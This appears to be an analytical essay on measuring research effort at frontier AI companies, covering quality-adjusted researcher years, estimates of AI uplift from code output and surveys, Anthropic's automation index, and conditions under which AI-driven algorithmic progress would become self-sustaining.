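If people and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions, how much a QARY adds to research effort depends on whether staff or compute is scarce. A laboratory with enough staff for 50 experiments and enough compute for 100 can double its effort by doubling its staff. If it had the same compute but enough staff for 150 experiments, it would gain nothing by hiring. A QARY count would therefore track effort perfectly while staff are scarce, but would be useless for measuring it when compute is scarce.

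The Cobb-Douglas case lies in between. Ho and Whitfill multiply the return by labour's share of spending to find the return to researchers alone. If that share is one third, a return of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and doubling QARYs while compute stays fixed would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by about 25% (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25) rather than 95%.

### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could measure and, they think, feasibly share. Those most relevant to research effort are below.

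| Requested data | Use | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | growth of algorithmic efficiency | uncertain estimates |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | growth of human effort | total headcounts |
| Spending on experimental compute, by research area and year | compute's share and growth | estimates for a few companies |
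| Spending on inference compute, by research area and year | AI systems' share and growth | almost nothing |
| Total research spending, with a price index | a direct measure of effort | some compute spending, with no series over time |
| Spending on training data | data's contribution to capabilities | very few estimates |

They also ask for evidence on how much AI tools raise researchers' productivity. Separating staff by seniority would be especially useful for QARYs, because analysts could give senior researchers, junior researchers and engineers different weights. These weights would not capture differences in quality between people at the same level.

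Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute, to measure how well one substitutes for the other. This would be expensive, though using AI systems in place of the extra people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

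The three answers would show whether researchers and compute are complements. Suppose managers expect 1.2 times as much progress from doubling researchers, 1.5 times from doubling compute, and twice as much from doubling both. The separate gains multiply to 1.8, which is less than 2, so each input adds more when the other grows too, making them complements. In the equation above, these answers correspond to σ = 0.5. With σ = 2.58, the separate gains would be 1.30 and 1.64, which multiply to 2.13, more than the gain from doubling both.

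Managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish 1.8 from 2.13, but their answers about researchers alone would still be a useful check on the spending shares. If the labour share is one third and progress is proportional to effort, managers should expect about 26% more progress from twice as many researchers. If most of them expected 5% or 80% instead, weighting by spending would be seriously misleading.

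## Counting research done by AI systems

AI systems now do part of the research at frontier AI companies, so headcount no longer measures research effort there. Suppose a company doubles its researchers in a year in which its algorithms become three times as efficient. The return to research effort, measured by headcount, is ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.6. If AI tools also double what each researcher can do, effort grows fourfold and the return is ln 3 / ln 4 ≈ 0.8.

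One way to account for AI systems' contribution is to multiply human years by an uplift factor, so that 100 researchers with an uplift of 2 supply 200 QARYs a year. As with researcher quality, a constant uplift cancels out of the return, so only changes in uplift matter. Multiplication works badly when AI systems work alone, because a company with no human researchers would be counted as having no research effort, however much its AI systems discovered. The alternative is to count AI work as a separate input and add it to the human total.

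Under either method, the return that economists estimated from human research may not apply to AI research. The exponent λ is below 1 partly because people duplicate one another's work. Thousands of copies of one model might duplicate more, because they tend to produce the same ideas, or less, because they can share notes instantly. Cunningham and colleagues apply human data to AI by assuming, rather than showing, that every input in their combined measure of effort acts on existing knowledge in the same way.

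### From lines of code to uplift

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that contributors to the company's shared codebase were adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued the following month that this implies an uplift of more than 2x. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

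Kwa begins with a Cobb-Douglas equation for a researcher's output:

Y = code^s · other^(1−s)

Here s is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI tools, and "other" covers thinking, writing and everything else. If AI speeds up only the coding, and code output rises by a factor M, the uplift is

U = M^s

With s = 0.5 and M = 8, U is √8 ≈ 2.83.

This equation fixes how easily code can replace other work (σ = 1), so Kwa repeated the calculation with other values of σ, assuming that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. The uplift is nearly the same whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on other work, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster, which frees a lot of time. If they are substitutes, researchers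 spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller speedup can explain the eightfold rise.

The last column below repeats the calculation for a rise of 2.67x instead of 8x.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour (8x code) | Time spent coding afterwards (8x code) | Uplift (8x code) | Uplift (2.67x code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 | 1.50 |

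The stability in the fourth column is partly luck. For σ close to 1, changing it shifts ln U by about

s(1−s) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when M = e² ≈ 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. The uplift varies more with σ at 2.67x than at 8x.

The 2.67x figure comes from an objection by Nate Rush, who commented on a draft. He suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and that about half of the code might have very little value. Useful code would then have risen by a factor of 8 / (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.67, and the uplift would be below 2 for every value of σ in the table. If coding takes half of researchers' time and σ = 1, an uplift of 2 requires four times as much useful code.

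Kwa has some evidence on how wordy AI code is. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI (95% interval). He replies that Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code, so wordiness cannot explain much of that rise. This reasonably answers the first half of Rush's objection but does less to answer the second, because people also write more things they don't need when code takes less effort to write. Kwa's own examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

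The share of time spent coding matters just as much. Kwa set it at 50% because that was roughly the median answer among people he asked, and he acknowledged that a fuller analysis should vary it. Even if every line is useful, the uplift is 8^(1/3) = 2 when researchers spend a third of their time coding, so his conclusion fails if they spent less than that. At a quarter, the uplift is about 1.7.

Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. That would lower the uplift to 2.33–2.66, or to 1.84–2.08 if AI code is also 1.83 times as wordy. But if AI made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate would rise to 3.22. His central estimate is about 2.5.

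He also argues that other work cannot be a strict bottleneck, because code output could then have at most doubled. A reader of Kwa's post on LessWrong pointed out that this assumes researchers waste no code. If they write code because it is easy or fun, code output could rise eightfold even with a strict bottleneck and almost no extra research.

### What researchers report

Surveys avoid the problem of valuing code but depend on people's judgement of their own work. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier research on the gap between perceived and actual gains. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

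Anthropic's staff reported a much larger uplift of roughly 4x from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal 4x uplift would mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having the model and having all its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour. The staff may have meant something weaker, such as finishing four times as many tasks. An earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had only 16 respondents, whose estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x.

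METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Records of actual work are more objective, but they cover only the tasks that people choose to give to AI. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code and estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. Savings on these tasks can overstate the overall gain in productivity. For example, someone who becomes ten times as fast at tasks that used to take a fifth of their time can do the same work in 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of the original time, so they are only about 1.2 times as productive overall.

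### From uplift to the pace of progress

Output per person, uplift and the pace of progress are different quantities, and the same change in AI tools can affect them by very different amounts. Code output per person rose eightfold at Anthropic, and Kwa's simplest model turns this into an uplift of 2.83. To estimate the effect on the pace of progress, he uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

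pace = (labour speedup)^0.55 · (compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. If the exponent on labour were one third, like the salary share of spending that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the same uplift would make progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 8.

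Kwa's uplift is also serial, meaning that every researcher works faster. This is more valuable than a proportional increase in the number of researchers, who duplicate some of one another's work. If λ = 0.5 and compute is not a constraint, making everyone 2.5 times as fast raises the rate of discovery as much as having 2.5² = 6.25 times as many researchers. Multiplying a QARY count by 2.5 would then understate AI's contribution.

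This helps explain how Anthropic could report a 4x uplift in April 2026 and also say that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress. The company has not published how it reached that conclusion. By September it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

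Mowshowitz was writing about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, so AI's effect could be smaller than a doubling. If AI accounted for 60% of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale, for example, it raised the pace by 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5x, and other changes, such as more compute, accounted for the rest. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

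Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding unreleased models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

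### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

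Anthropic applied the scale to Slack messages and other internal records. Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Claude models rated the work. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

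Even perfect ratings would not give an uplift factor. Suppose a team used to do 100 tasks a month and still does those 100 itself, while Claude leads 35 new ones. Claude leads 35/135 ≈ 26% of the work but has saved the team no time, and the effect on research depends entirely on what the new tasks are worth. If Claude instead took over 26 of the original 100 tasks, and these had used 26% of the team's time, the team could do up to 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much as before. The index is more useful for showing how quickly AI's role is changing than for measuring effort.

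### A common scale for human and AI work

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) measures AI research effort as an equivalent number of human researchers. The number rises when companies run more copies of a model, or when each copy becomes more capable or cheaper to run. Because AI research effort measured this way grows much faster than the human research workforce, it would make up most of the total soon after the two were roughly equal. The QARY extends naturally to AI research in this way, but this requires an exchange rate between AI work and human work.

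Anthropic's own figures show how much the count depends on that rate. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. Over a full year, that many agents would work 30,000 × 8,760 ≈ 263 million hours. At 2,000 hours per QARY, this is about 131,000 QARYs if an agent's hour is worth as much as a standard researcher's, 13,000 at a weight of 0.1, and 131 at a weight of 0.001. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in total, so the agents could account for anything from a negligible share to almost all of the research effort.

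Cunningham and colleagues write the number of effective AI researchers as

N = K · C^γ

K is the inference compute that runs the AI systems, C is their capability, and γ determines how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a published scale based on the combined benchmark scores of Ho, Denain and colleagues, and set C = e^ECI. Older estimates of how far developers can trade training compute for inference compute imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, one more ECI point makes the same inference compute equivalent to 16–35% more researchers. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8 make it equivalent to between 11 and about 120 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the γ estimate is out of date and combines two studies that used different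 tasks and models.

A single exchange rate may not exist at all. If AI improves some algorithms much more easily than others, its hours are worth a lot until those algorithms stop being the constraint. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ start out equally efficient and AI can improve only A₂. Even an infinite improvement in A₂ would only double overall efficiency. The AI's work could at first look equivalent to that of thousands of researchers and then become almost worthless, while human researchers working on A₁ become more valuable.

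### Why a return of 1 matters

The exchange rate becomes critical if AI replaces all research labour on a fixed stock of hardware. Research labour L is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency A, as in Eth and Davidson's calculation, and progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β, that is, if the return is above 1. At a return of exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate, and below 1 each doubling takes longer than the one before.

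The return determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it does so. Since the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), each doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the previous one. The table is based on an assumed first doubling time of 7.6 months, the pace at which efficiency triples in a year.

| λ | β | Return | Change in doubling time, each doubling | Time until growth becomes infinite in the model |
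|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 7% longer | never |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 7% shorter | about 9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 16% shorter | about 4 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 29% shorter | about 2 years |

Infinite growth is impossible, so the last column shows only how quickly the model would break down. The bottom two rows have the same return but very different speeds.

The threshold is 1 only if labour is the only research input and is proportional to A. If experimental compute also matters but stays fixed, and labour contributes a third of research effort, the return has to exceed 3.

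### The estimates of 9% and 15%

AI has not replaced all research labour, so Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also applies to partial automation. They ask whether progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

(return to research) × (effect of capability on effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

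Each term is an elasticity. They used their own estimate of 1 for the return and 6.5 for the last term, based on the relationship between training compute and ECI across models. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 ECI points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

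To estimate the actual effect, they assumed an uplift of about 1 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and took the reported 4x uplift at face value. Over 16 ECI points, this is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, well below the threshold. They think 4x is very likely too high, and it also measures human productivity instead of total research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a 4x uplift raises total effort by a factor of 2.1, or about 5% per point.

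But the threshold is as uncertain as the pace of algorithmic progress. The next table keeps effort tripling each year.

| Algorithmic progress | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x a year | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3x a year | 1 | 15% |
| 10x a year | 2.1 | 7% |

At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, the 9% estimate is above the threshold. That estimate is also an average over 16 points, so the effect of recent points could be larger. If uplift took 12 points to reach 2x and only four more to reach 4x, each of the last four points raised it by 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

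They also suggest calculating the effect as γ · S_K, where S_K is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. With γ at 0.3, S_K would have to exceed about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. With γ at 0.15, even a share of 100% would fall slightly short. No company publishes this share. METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled doesn't show that the threshold has been passed, because Anthropic's staff and compute were growing quickly over the same period.

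### Proposed measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They do not expect any measure to be reliable on its own. The measures most relevant to research effort are below.

| Measure | Use in counting effort | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | shows which work AI has taken over | requires time-tracking |
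| Number of researchers | the human part of effort | does not include AI work |
| How compute is distributed | could show how much runs AI researchers | commercially sensitive |
| Capital's share of research spending | shows a shift from people to computing | also changes with prices |
| Staff surveys | direct estimates of uplift | people misjudge their own productivity |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | could give an exchange rate | expensive |

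Chan and colleagues think companies could track headcount, compute and capital's share relatively easily. They suggest that governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and publish only industry totals. This would address a problem that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also identifies: nearly all the evidence on automated research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

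Capital's share of research spending can rise even when AI takes over no additional work. If a company spends $50 million on researchers and $100 million on compute, capital's share is 67%. If chip prices then rise by 50% and the company buys the same number of chips, the share rises to 75%.

Data on how researchers spend their time would be especially useful for testing Kwa's argument. If he is right that useful code rose eightfold and that researchers used to spend half their time coding, they should now spend about 17% of their time on it if σ is 0.5, 50% if σ is 1 and 83% if σ is 2. A company could also ask a random sample of researchers what they were doing at random moments, and whether they would have written the code if they had to do it by hand.
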